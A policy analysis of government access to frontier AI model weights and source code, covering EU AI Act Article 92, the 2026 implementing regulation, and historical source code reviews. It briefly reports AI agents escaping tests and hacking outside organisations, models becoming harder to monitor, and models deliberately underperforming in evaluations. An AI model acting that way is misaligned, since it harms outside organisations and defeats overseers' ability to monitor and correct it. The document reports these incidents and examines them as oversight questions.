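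The total risk depends heavily on the principle used to admit governments. A rule that both risks must be 1% or lower admits A to D, for a total of 5.8%. If the developer instead admits only allies, and these happen to be A, C, H and J, it still admits four governments, but the total risk is 20.7%, as high as if it had admitted the first eight.

These sums probably overstate the danger somewhat. One group of hackers might use the same method against several testers, and breaches that happen together raise the total risk less than independent ones. A developer can also change its safeguards after the first leak, which makes the copies held by other governments less useful.

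### Good terms can spread too

A first agreement can also help a developer resist later demands. If a respected tester accepts strict conditions, the next government will find it harder to call them insulting or unworkable. A national cyber agency that wants unrestricted use of Mythos, for example, would have to explain why it needs more than ENISA got.

In the example, suppose A agrees to security measures that halve the chance of a leak, and the developer then requires them of everyone. The measures don't reduce the risk of legal compulsion. With all ten governments admitted, the total risk falls from 37.5% to 29.2%. If the developer also refuses any government whose risk of a leak is still above 1%, it excludes H, I and J. The total risk from the remaining seven is 12.3%, compared with 15.8% without the measures. The strict terms reduce the risk from each tester, but the developer gains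 more from having a reason to refuse the three riskiest governments.

Competition between developers makes such terms harder to maintain. A government that dislikes Anthropic's conditions can ask OpenAI for better ones, as the Commission could in May, and then demand at least as much in its next negotiation with Anthropic. The terms also have to be public to serve as a model for other agreements. Other governments don't know what security ENISA promised, so Anthropic cannot easily hold them to the same standard.

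The Commission's blueprint could make some of these conditions public. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that if Europe's rules differ too much from those of its partners, developers may face several inconsistent processes for granting access. Each government could then cite its own precedent, and a developer could have to meet the most demanding parts of all of them.

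## The European Union's legal power to demand model weights

ENISA got access to Mythos by agreement, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to order a developer to open a model for examination. The power comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for using Article 92, does mention weights. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

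### When the AI Office can open an evaluation

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents and answers it has gathered under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and it does not have to request documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

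If officials suspected that a developer had exaggerated its own tests for biological risk, they would have to ask for the test reports before they could ask for the model. But they could evaluate the model without first requesting the reports if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts formally warned them that it could help an amateur make a pathogen.

Every request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing, according to the European Commission's current text of the article. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

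### What an access decision can contain

Under the July regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model answers and how many requests it can handle. These details can determine whether a test is possible. A tester looking for a rare failure might need 50,000 answers, which would take almost 35 days at one answer a minute.

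The access may include:

- an API
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during interaction with the model.

Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation expressly allows for more. Modifying the system's state could mean, for example, changing a model's activations partway through an answer to see whether an ability it seemed to lack appears.

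The list does not mention versions without safeguards, which Uuk had asked the Commission to include. But developers' own staff use such versions, so the clause on employee access probably covers them. The developer must also make sure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation, and a model's refusal to answer any dangerous question is arguably such a constraint.

The regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means a copy. The Commission could require the developer to let testers work with the weights inside its data centre, or to send the weights to Brussels. The difference matters to a developer worried about theft, because a copy held in Brussels could be stolen from there.

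A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3%. Christoph also explains that Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

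The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### What industry won and lost

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* record much of its wording. Two trade associations wanted extensive changes: CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

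| Subject | March draft | July regulation | Result for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of access | Long list, including weights and employee-level access | Same list, expressly open-ended, but access must be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives | Mostly lost |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Developer may have to "disable and remove" them | Developer may have to disable them | Small gain |
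| Developer's say over experts | No formal right to object | Right to submit reasoned observations | Partial win |
| Experts' ties to industry | Commission considers contracts with the developer in the past 12 months | Commission also considers contracts with other developers and earlier evaluation work, and experts must declare their interests | Partial win |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | Partial win (CCIA Europe wanted four weeks) |
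| Interim measures | Allowed | Allowed | Lost |

BSA also asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in competition cases. The Commission granted neither, and a developer still has to keep its written case to 50 pages, not counting annexes.

Industry therefore got better procedures but barely narrowed what the Commission can ask to see. All the broad access powers that the Future of Life Institute had supported remained. The Institute also got the declarations of interest, but not the published summaries of findings that Uuk wanted, so the public may never learn what an evaluation found.

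### Whether the Act covers weights

Both associations argued that the Commission was giving itself powers that are not in the Act. Article 92 refers to access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An implementing regulation can add detail to a law but cannot extend it.

The wording gives the Commission a good argument that it can access weights. BSA itself calls the wording "deliberately open-ended", and the word "including" shows that source code is only an example. It would also be strange to let officials read the programs around a model but not examine its weights. The associations have a stronger argument against a demand for a copy, because the article provides for access to a model *through* technical means, which more naturally describes examining something than taking possession of it. The Court of Justice could settle the matter,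 since Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* says it can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act.

CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to make access a last resort and APIs the preferred method. The Act has a last-resort rule in Article 74, which lets national authorities see the source code of a high-risk AI system only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 92 contains no such condition for source code or weights, which suggests that legislators did not intend one. Article 78(2) sets a weaker limit, restricting authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. The July regulation uses the softer word "appropriate", but it cannot override the Act, so a developer could still challenge a demand for weights as unnecessary.

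The main technical disagreement is whether the AI Office ever needs the weights. BSA says controlled API access, joint testing or secure hardware can fully achieve the office's aims. It points out that the Code of Practice accepts such methods for outside evaluators and does not require developers to hand over weights. It also says that regulators who order developers to guard their weights closely should not make them give others access, and that less trustworthy governments would copy the demand. Uuk replies that some risks cannot be detected through an ordinary API, especially when a model deliberately underperforms.

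An API that exposes activations and gradients would meet much of Uuk's concern without giving anyone a copy of the weights, as Charnock and colleagues argue. But the tester must trust the developer to expose the real internals of the right model. That is reasonable when a developer has invited AISI to look for faults, but harder to accept when the Commission is investigating whether the developer broke the law. The Commission therefore has a case for direct access to weights in a contested investigation, preferably on the developer's premises, but a weak case for routine copies.

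BSA also wanted source code removed from the list because it saw no added value in it, but the Act itself names source code, and reading the code can show how a safeguard works. BSA's objection about hosting was stronger. Developers often sell models through other companies' clouds and may have no right to give officials access to those servers. Thousands of unconnected organisations may be running copies of an open-weight model. The Commission did not limit the final text to servers that the developer controls, so a developer could receive an order that it cannot carry out in full.

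### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a developer that watches the tests could adapt the model to pass them. British officials had the same worry in 2023 and negotiated a similar promise from the companies.

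CCIA Europe argued that the power conflicts with Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. This legal argument is not very convincing, because the Commission enforces Article 55 and could hardly fine a developer for obeying its own order. But CCIA Europe also warned that data protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators may require the same logs, and the Commission cannot act on behalf of all of them.

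BSA objected that Article 92 does not mention logs, and that without them a developer cannot check whether officials used their access only for the stated purpose. The Commission can reply to the first point that Article 92 tells it to set "the conditions for the evaluations", but it has no comparable answer to the second. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation without logs, the developer would have no record of how it happened and little evidence for a compensation claim.

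The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise, because detecting theft requires much less information than following a test. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A tester who collects 100,000 answers of 5 kilobytes each takes away half a gigabyte, one two-thousandth as much. A meter that records only the volume of outgoing data would therefore reveal an attempt to copy the weights without revealing the tester's questions. Such a meter could be the core of the logging protocol that BSA proposed the two sides agree on. However, the regulation lets the Commission decide what is necessary, and a developer that disagrees has to comply or go to court.

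### The outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so people outside the Commission may handle a developer's most valuable secrets. It can choose the experts from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel.

CCIA Europe and the Future of Life Institute both thought the draft's rules on independence were too weak, but for different reasons. CCIA Europe feared that an expert who examined several competing developers would carry secrets from one to another. The institute's Uuk feared that experts with links to a developer would be too lenient with it. Because few people have the necessary skills, Uuk proposed letting experts come directly from AI companies until August 2028, with stricter rules after that.

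Under the final text, the Commission is to consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with developers, has previously carried out evaluations for the Commission, or has had a contract with any developer within a period covering at least the past 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so an engineer who left OpenAI six months ago could in principle examine Anthropic's weights.

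Anthropic could then submit reasoned observations against the appointment. But the regulation does not stop the expert from starting work in the meantime, and the Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The clause also mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, although the right to make them is in paragraph 5. A court would probably correct this when interpreting the text, but lawyers could still dispute it.

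CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to verify that every expert had proper security protections in place before appointment. The Commission only has to "take into account and assess" those protections, although experts must commit to maintaining appropriate security and the Commission may dismiss those who don't. CCIA Europe also asked for a duty to delete data, which the regulation now imposes by applying Article 78(2) to experts.

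Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on experts joining AI companies after an evaluation did not make it into the regulation. The regulation is stricter with a developer's outside lawyers and technical advisers, even though they see less. When the developer faces a fine, they may read the Commission's file without redactions, but they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation. The regulation has no such rule for the expert who examined the weights.

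### Keeping the weights safe in Brussels

Several secrecy duties protect what a developer hands over. Article 78 obliges the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. Authorities must have adequate and effective cybersecurity and delete data when they no longer need it. Article 339 of the EU treaty binds officials to professional secrecy even after they leave their posts, and the regulation extends the duty to outside experts.

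An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these protections go too far because the "strictly necessary" standard is undefined and puts an unreasonable burden on regulators. Developers, however, will notice the exceptions. Under *Article 78*, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality agreement with them. It may also disclose information that a company considers secret if it sees an overriding interest in doing so, and the company has one week to object. In a case against one developer, that developer's outside advisers could read a competitor's unredacted documents if the Commission had them on file.

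These duties would not stop a hacker, so protection against theft depends more on the Commission's computers and staff. Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 just before the powers took effect. The Commission can also call on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and the 60-member Scientific Panel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a non-profit organisation, to raise the number of staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160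 by 2030.

A team of 40 may be large enough to run a good evaluation, but guarding a copy of frontier weights requires a sealed cluster of AI chips, physical security and people watching for intruders at all hours. Some of the world's best hackers would try to break in. No theft of an AI developer's secrets from the AI Office has become public, but the office has barely begun to collect any. In December 2020 hackers broke into another EU regulator, the European Medicines Agency, and took documents about the Covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. Some of the documents later appeared online.

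The companies could survive that leak because patents protected much of the vaccine and few rivals could manufacture it, but anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights. The Commission therefore has good reason not to take a copy until it can show that it would protect it about as well as the developer does. The regulation allows the Commission to wait until then but does not require it to.

### Enforcement so far

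The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not send them to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

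The AI Office's first big cases came from the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews first reported in October that the Commission was investigating, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that month that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

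In November the Commission asked for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

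No decision demanding access to a model under Article 92 has become public. The AI Office can conduct a compliance evaluation if it finds the formal replies insufficient. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, campaigners call for it to use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The companies have a legal defence that could also limit the Commission's access to new models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers told Euronews in October that this exclusion might cover the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests.

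Stanciuc reports that the Commission would probably answer that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this, because it obliges developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks from their development as well as from their sale and use. That duty would achieve little if it began only at release. But the definition is still a problem for the Commission if a model never reached the market. The outcome may therefore depend on whether each model involved was already on sale in Europe at the time.

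If the companies' reading is right, the Commission cannot compel access to a model before its release. The AI Office can impose fines, but it might have to wait for a model's public release to test it, whereas AISI has tested many unreleased models by agreement, without legal powers. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and argue that the Act does not apply to it.

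### When Brussels orders what Washington forbids

The American ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended 33 days before the Commission's powers took effect, so no developer has yet faced contradictory orders. That could easily change, because the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement with a single letter and reserved the right to reinstate the one it withdrew in June.

Suppose the Commission ordered an American developer to give Commission officials access to a model's weights, and the department forbade it. If the developer obeyed the Commission, it would risk criminal and civil penalties at home. If it obeyed the department, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its revenue and might order it to withdraw the model from Europe. A company that earns more than 3% of its revenue in the EU would lose more from a year's exclusion from that market than it would pay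 under the maximum fine.

The July regulation has no clause on conflicting foreign law. The developer could apply for an American licence and ask the Commission for more time, which the Commission may grant if the request is well founded and the delay would not harm the investigation. It could also sue in the EU courts. The order would stay in force unless the judges suspended it, and they can also reduce or cancel a fine. The developer would argue that it had no lawful way to comply, while the Commission could reply that the company chose to sell in Europe and knew what the Act required.

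A narrower demand might avoid the conflict. The Commerce Department has traditionally held that using a model through an API is not an export, so the Commission could test the model that way without a licence unless the department issued another order like the one in June. If the Commission needed to examine the weights, it could appoint an American citizen as its independent expert to do the work at the developer's offices in the United States. The deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens, and even the June order restricted only foreigners. The expert could then send the Commission a report on the model's dangers without any of the weights or code, although the department might still object to some of the contents.

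An informal request from the White House, like the one that delayed AISI's tests in September, would leave the developer in a weaker legal position than a formal ban, because the developer could not tell the Commission that American law prevented it from complying. It would have to either disobey a binding European order or displease its own government, which could also hurt it. The dispute might spread beyond regulators. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

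## Source code shown to foreign governments in exchange for market access

Governments asked foreign software companies for source code long before anyone asked for model weights. Customers usually get only a program's object code, which they can run but can't easily read. A ministry that fears a backdoor in a foreign product therefore wants to read the source code, and it can block sales until the company agrees to show it.

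### Microsoft opens Windows to governments

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003. Governments that joined could read the Windows source code free of charge, visit the company's offices in Redmond and question its engineers, according to Microsoft (2003). Atlas was one of the first to sign, on behalf of a Russian communications agency. Its director said the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft's products. China also signed that year.

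Microsoft opened its source code review program only to some governments. Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) reports that about 60 countries qualified, mainly because they had laws and policies that would discourage their governments from appropriating Microsoft's intellectual property. An AI developer could choose between governments on the same basis. But Russia and China were among the first to join Microsoft's program, so either the test was lenient or Microsoft also considered the size of the market.

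Fortune (2016) put the membership of Microsoft's Government Security Program at roughly 40 countries and international organisations. Microsoft's current description, *Government Security Program*, puts it at "over 40", represented by more than 100 agencies. Microsoft has therefore shown its code to some governments for over 20 years without having to show it to all of them.

Members of Microsoft's source code programme can search selected code through a secure, read-only website. They usually have to do this before visiting one of four Transparency Centers for a deeper inspection. At the Brussels centre they can also run analysis tools on the code in a controlled setting, according to CIO's *Microsoft lets EU governments inspect source code for security issues*. Microsoft lists looking for vulnerabilities as one purpose of the online access.

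### China asks for the code and gets a reading room

In September 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology. Procurement rules issued on 26 December required companies to file their source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) also lists requirements that Chinese owners hold the intellectual property in certain products and that suppliers do research in China. By 2019, 75% of the banks' technology had to count as secure and controllable.

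China had a real security concern, because Edward Snowden had disclosed that American spy agencies planted code in exported technology. But requiring Chinese ownership of patents does not make a program safer, so the rules also look like an attempt to replace foreign suppliers.

The White House and American companies protested loudly. Chinese banks probably objected too, because they ran critical operations on IBM and Oracle products and would be blamed if domestic replacements failed, according to an analyst in Martina and Shih's *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015). Regulators suspended the rules on 13 April 2015. A Chinese official explained that parts of them did not fit the country's "national principles and positions", according to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, by the trade association USITO. A few months later, the regulator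 called in Cisco, IBM and Microsoft to discuss bringing the rules back, according to Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*.

In October 2015 IBM confirmed that it let certain countries review parts of its source code. Menn's *Why IBM lets certain countries including China review its source code* cites a person familiar with the policy who said China was one of them. Reviewers had to use an IBM security application and could not take the code out of the room. IBM said nobody could copy or alter it. China had demanded code it could keep on file, but IBM allowed it only a supervised review of selected parts.

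### Russia reviews a program that guards the Pentagon

Russia required source code reviews before it would approve foreign security products such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Its security service, the FSB, ran some of the reviews, and FSTEC, a defence agency, ran others. According to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), FSTEC reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and 28 in the three years before the article. A company that refused could wait indefinitely for approval in a technology market worth an estimated $18.4 billion a year.

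Cisco, IBM, SAP, McAfee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to source code reviews but set conditions. McAfee held its reviews on company premises in the United States, and SAP used a secure site in Germany. Cisco said it checked the code for exploitable faults before showing it to anyone.

The most controversial review involved ArcSight, an HPE program that warns analysts of possible attacks on their network. Much of the US military relied on it, including for a network that carries classified information. *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (Reuters, October 2017) revealed that Echelon, a testing company with close ties to the Russian military, had reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC in 2016. HPE said such reviews took place under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code left the premises. HPE had not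 told the Pentagon agency that maintains military networks about the review, and military contracts did not specifically require it to.

The security software company Symantec had stopped allowing reviews in early 2016 because it considered one of the Russian laboratories too close to the state. Its chief executive, Greg Clark, later extended the refusal to every foreign government. In *Symantec CEO says source code reviews pose unacceptable risk* (Volz and Schectman, 2017), he said the decision was easier because Symantec sold relatively little in Russia. McAfee ended foreign government reviews later that month, according to Reuters (2017). Micro Focus, the British company that had just bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive's approval for any review.

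### India and the demand that may already have lapsed

On 11 January 2026 Reuters reported that India was proposing to make smartphone companies share source code with the government. The story, which Dawn published as *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026), described 83 security standards that officials were considering making legally binding. Indian laboratories would analyse the source code and possibly test it. Companies would also have to tell a government centre about major software updates before releasing them.

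MAIT, the industry group representing Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi in India, had replied in a confidential document that a source code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. The companies also argued that no other country required one. This was a fair point about phones, and Apple had refused a Chinese request for its code between 2014 and 2016. But Russia had required similar reviews of security software for years.

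The government denied the story the same day. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026) said the IT ministry "refutes" the claim that it was proposing to force companies to share source code, and called its talks with them routine. The government's fact-checking unit called the report "fake", according to The Wire's *Union Govt Refutes Report*. PTI's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026) reported that MAIT said three days later that a government memorandum of 18 June 2025 had overruled any earlier suggestion that sharing was mandatory.

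*No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026) explains how both accounts could be partly right. A standard issued in April 2023 said that test laboratories would review source code, but India never enforced it. The June 2025 memorandum replaced that wording with a requirement for the company's own test report, which leaves out intellectual property but must summarise the number and severity of the vulnerabilities the company found. Reuters seems to have relied on documents that referred to the old version, which the industry also treated as current in its own papers. Calling the Reuters report "fake" was therefore too strong, because the demand had existed on paper, though the government had apparently dropped it seven months before the report.

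The replacement requires a company to reveal much less, but officials have to trust the company's own tests, so it is a poor way to find a backdoor that the company itself planted.

### What a reviewer can take out of the room

A supervised room lets the company control which code reviewers see, on which machine and for how long. The time limit matters because a reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read a product with ten million lines of code. A small team on a short visit therefore has to choose what to read, unless it can run tools that search the rest. AI models can now find flaws in code quickly, so a company that lets reviewers bring their own tools reveals much more than it would have in 2015.

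Reviewers can still remember what they read in the room. A serious flaw may be just a missing check on the length of an incoming message, which an engineer can describe in one sentence. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company had found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed. A former ArcSight security architect told Reuters that the review gave an adversary "inner access and potential exploits".

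A reviewer may also have to report vulnerabilities to its government. Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he was required to tell the Russian government about any vulnerabilities, but did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. Early warning lets a developer start on a fix, but Markov did not explain what would happen if the developer refused permission. A company can hardly rely on a veto that the reviewer's government might override.

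### Has a review ever led to an attack?

Nobody has publicly traced a cyberattack to one of these reviews. None of the current and former American officials Reuters asked could give an example, though they were suspicious of Russia's motives. Clark said Symantec had seen no "smoking gun" either.

The closest thing to an accusation of misuse is a leaked American diplomatic cable from June 2009 about TOPSEC, a Chinese security company that could see Windows source code under China's 2003 agreement with Microsoft. *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (2010), published by Redmond Channel Partner, reports that the diplomats saw a "strong possibility" that China was using the talents of such companies to improve its hacking. They suspected the company's staff, but the cable did not identify any attack that used the source code the staff had read. Microsoft replied that it managed and audited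 all reviews.

The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because an attack looks much the same whether the attacker found the flaw by reading source code or by probing the finished product. But a reviewer who found a flaw would still have had more work to do. An attacker who knew of a fault in ArcSight, for example, would have had to get past firewalls and other defences before getting into the military's networks.

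Microsoft has had more trouble with a different programme, which gives security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare protection for their customers. In July 2025 it cut back Chinese companies' access after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The new limits apply in countries where companies have to report vulnerabilities to their governments. A description of a known flaw is more useful to an attacker than millions of lines of code that may not contain one. The equivalent of such a description for an AI developer is a tester's list of working jailbreaks.

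### The American disclosure law

Congress responded to the Russian reviews in 2018 with section 1655 of its annual defence act. The law lets companies keep showing code to foreign governments, but bars the Pentagon from using certain products unless the vendor discloses such reviews. The Pentagon took six years to propose detailed rules, in a November 2024 amendment to its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*.

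The proposal is broader than the law. According to Steptoe's *DoD proposes new rules requiring disclosure of foreign access to software code*, it covers reviews by any foreign person as well as by governments, and treats commercial products the same as those made specially for the military. It also reaches back to August 2013, and Steptoe warns that many companies may not have the records. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that companies would have to disclose an obligation to allow a review even if no review has taken place.

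Under these terms, an AI developer that sold its model to the Pentagon would have to report if AISI staff had read the source code of its safeguards. It might even have to report that the EU's AI Act obliges it to show the Commission source code on request. AISI's usual tests would probably not count, because testers send prompts to the model without reading its code. The disclosure requirement would still allow foreign testing, but it would give developers that want military contracts a new reason to keep testers away from their code.

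### Treaties against forced disclosure

Several trade agreements restrict governments from demanding source code. They include the CPTPP, a pact among mostly Pacific countries that Britain joined in December 2024, and the USMCA, which binds the United States, Mexico and Canada. Britain and the EU made similar promises to each other in their trade agreement after Brexit.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Main limits and exceptions |
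|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Covers only mass-market software, and excludes software for critical infrastructure |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, on the same conditions | Regulators and courts may demand it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
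| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code | Courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting users' safety online may demand it, and wider exceptions apply to certification |

The CPTPP's exceptions are so broad that it would have allowed much of what China and Russia did if either had been a member. Software that runs a bank would probably count as critical infrastructure. HPE needed the ArcSight review to sell to the Russian public sector, and the relevant chapter does not apply to government procurement. India's old standard, which applied to phones for the general public, would have been much harder to defend.

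None of these clauses affects a voluntary arrangement like AISI's. They would also give little protection to an American developer facing a compulsory demand in Europe, because the United States is not in the CPTPP and has no comparable agreement with Britain or the EU. The EU–UK clause might protect Google DeepMind if a British company owns its code, but the British government would have to bring the complaint, and the Commission could invoke the exceptions.

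The US government has changed its position on trade rules that ban governments from demanding companies' source code. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such a ban in the World Trade Organization's talks on digital trade, saying it wanted to leave room for a domestic debate about regulating large technology companies. The text that negotiators published the following July contained no source code clause. The Trump administration has resumed seeking such commitments from individual countries. In an agreement signed in October 2025, for example, Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there.

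### Are weights source code?

Source code ordinarily means text that people write and a computer translates or executes. Training produces a model's weights, and developers normally store them in separate files that the source code loads. The Commission's July regulation also lists source code and weights as separate items. A government bound by the CPTPP could therefore argue that it may demand a model's weights even where it may not demand the short program that runs them.

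Developers have a better argument for protecting model weights under the USMCA's reference to algorithms. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Running a model fits that definition because the computer multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and those steps would produce nonsense without the weights. But the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are usually stored outside it.

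A developer could object that if the treaty protects source code but not separately stored weights, protection depends on how the developer arranges its files. Pasting the weights into the source code as a table would protect them without changing the model. The developer could also argue that negotiators wanted to stop governments from forcing companies to give up their most valuable technology, which for an AI company is the weights. Treaty interpretation does consider purpose, but the negotiators tied algorithms to source code when they could have protected trade secrets in general, so the narrower reading is more likely to win.

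Malaysia's promise differs because it covers not only source code but also technology and other proprietary knowledge, and secret weights easily fit either of those added categories. Negotiators who want to protect weights can use similar wording or name weights explicitly.

Even if a treaty did cover weights, its exceptions could still let a government demand them. The USMCA's exception is for specific investigations and examinations, so a regulator could demand the weights of a particular model that it suspected of helping people make pathogens. It would find it harder to justify a rule that every developer must hand over its weights before selling anything.

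### Why a copy of the weights is worth more

Stolen source code takes a lot of work to use. To compete with Microsoft using stolen Windows code, a company would have to understand the code, build it with the right tools and keep it compatible with other software. It would also struggle to sell the product openly. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the code and write a program to exploit it.

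A thief with enough chips can use nearly all of a model's abilities on the day they steal its weights, even without understanding how those abilities work. In this respect weights are more like object code than source code. But Microsoft sells its object code to anyone, while a closed-weight developer keeps its weights secret, so a government that asks for a copy of the weights is asking for both the finished product and the secret behind it.

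Officials also learn less from reading a model's weights than from reading source code. An engineer can see from a few pages of source code that a program sends data to an unknown address, but would learn almost nothing from reading weights. To look for a backdoor in a model, testers have to run it many times and study its activations, so they need computing power and permission to experiment. A read-only website like Microsoft's would not be enough.

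A supervised room that prevents copying can protect weights better than it protects source code, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Testers can still remember a jailbreak or the width of a model, just as Echelon's engineers could remember a flaw in the code they inspected.

Microsoft and IBM designed their source code reviews so that governments would never hold a usable copy, and the companies that dealt with Russia said they did the same. The long record of source code reviews with no attack traced to them is therefore better evidence for supervised access than for handing over copies.

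These reviews are most comparable to AI testing when the tester asks to read the AI company's source code. A filter that skips certain requests is much the same kind of flaw as a missing check in ArcSight, and the developer can fix both. The developer can also check the code for such gaps before the review, as Cisco did. Training code is more commercially sensitive, because a rival could adopt a good method without copying the code. But the rival would still need the data, the chips and months of training to build a model with it.

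## Britain's secret order to Apple and the fear of legal compulsion

Microsoft and IBM could set conditions on their source code reviews because they could have refused to hold them, though refusing might have lost them sales. A company that receives a legal order has much less choice, and the law may forbid it to tell anyone. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple such an order, called a technical capability notice. Ministers would not admit that it existed, and a tribunal confirmed it only after 22 months. AISI is part of the same government, so an AI developer has reason to ask what the government could obtain with a similar order from the institute, or from the developer's own London office.

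### What happened to Apple

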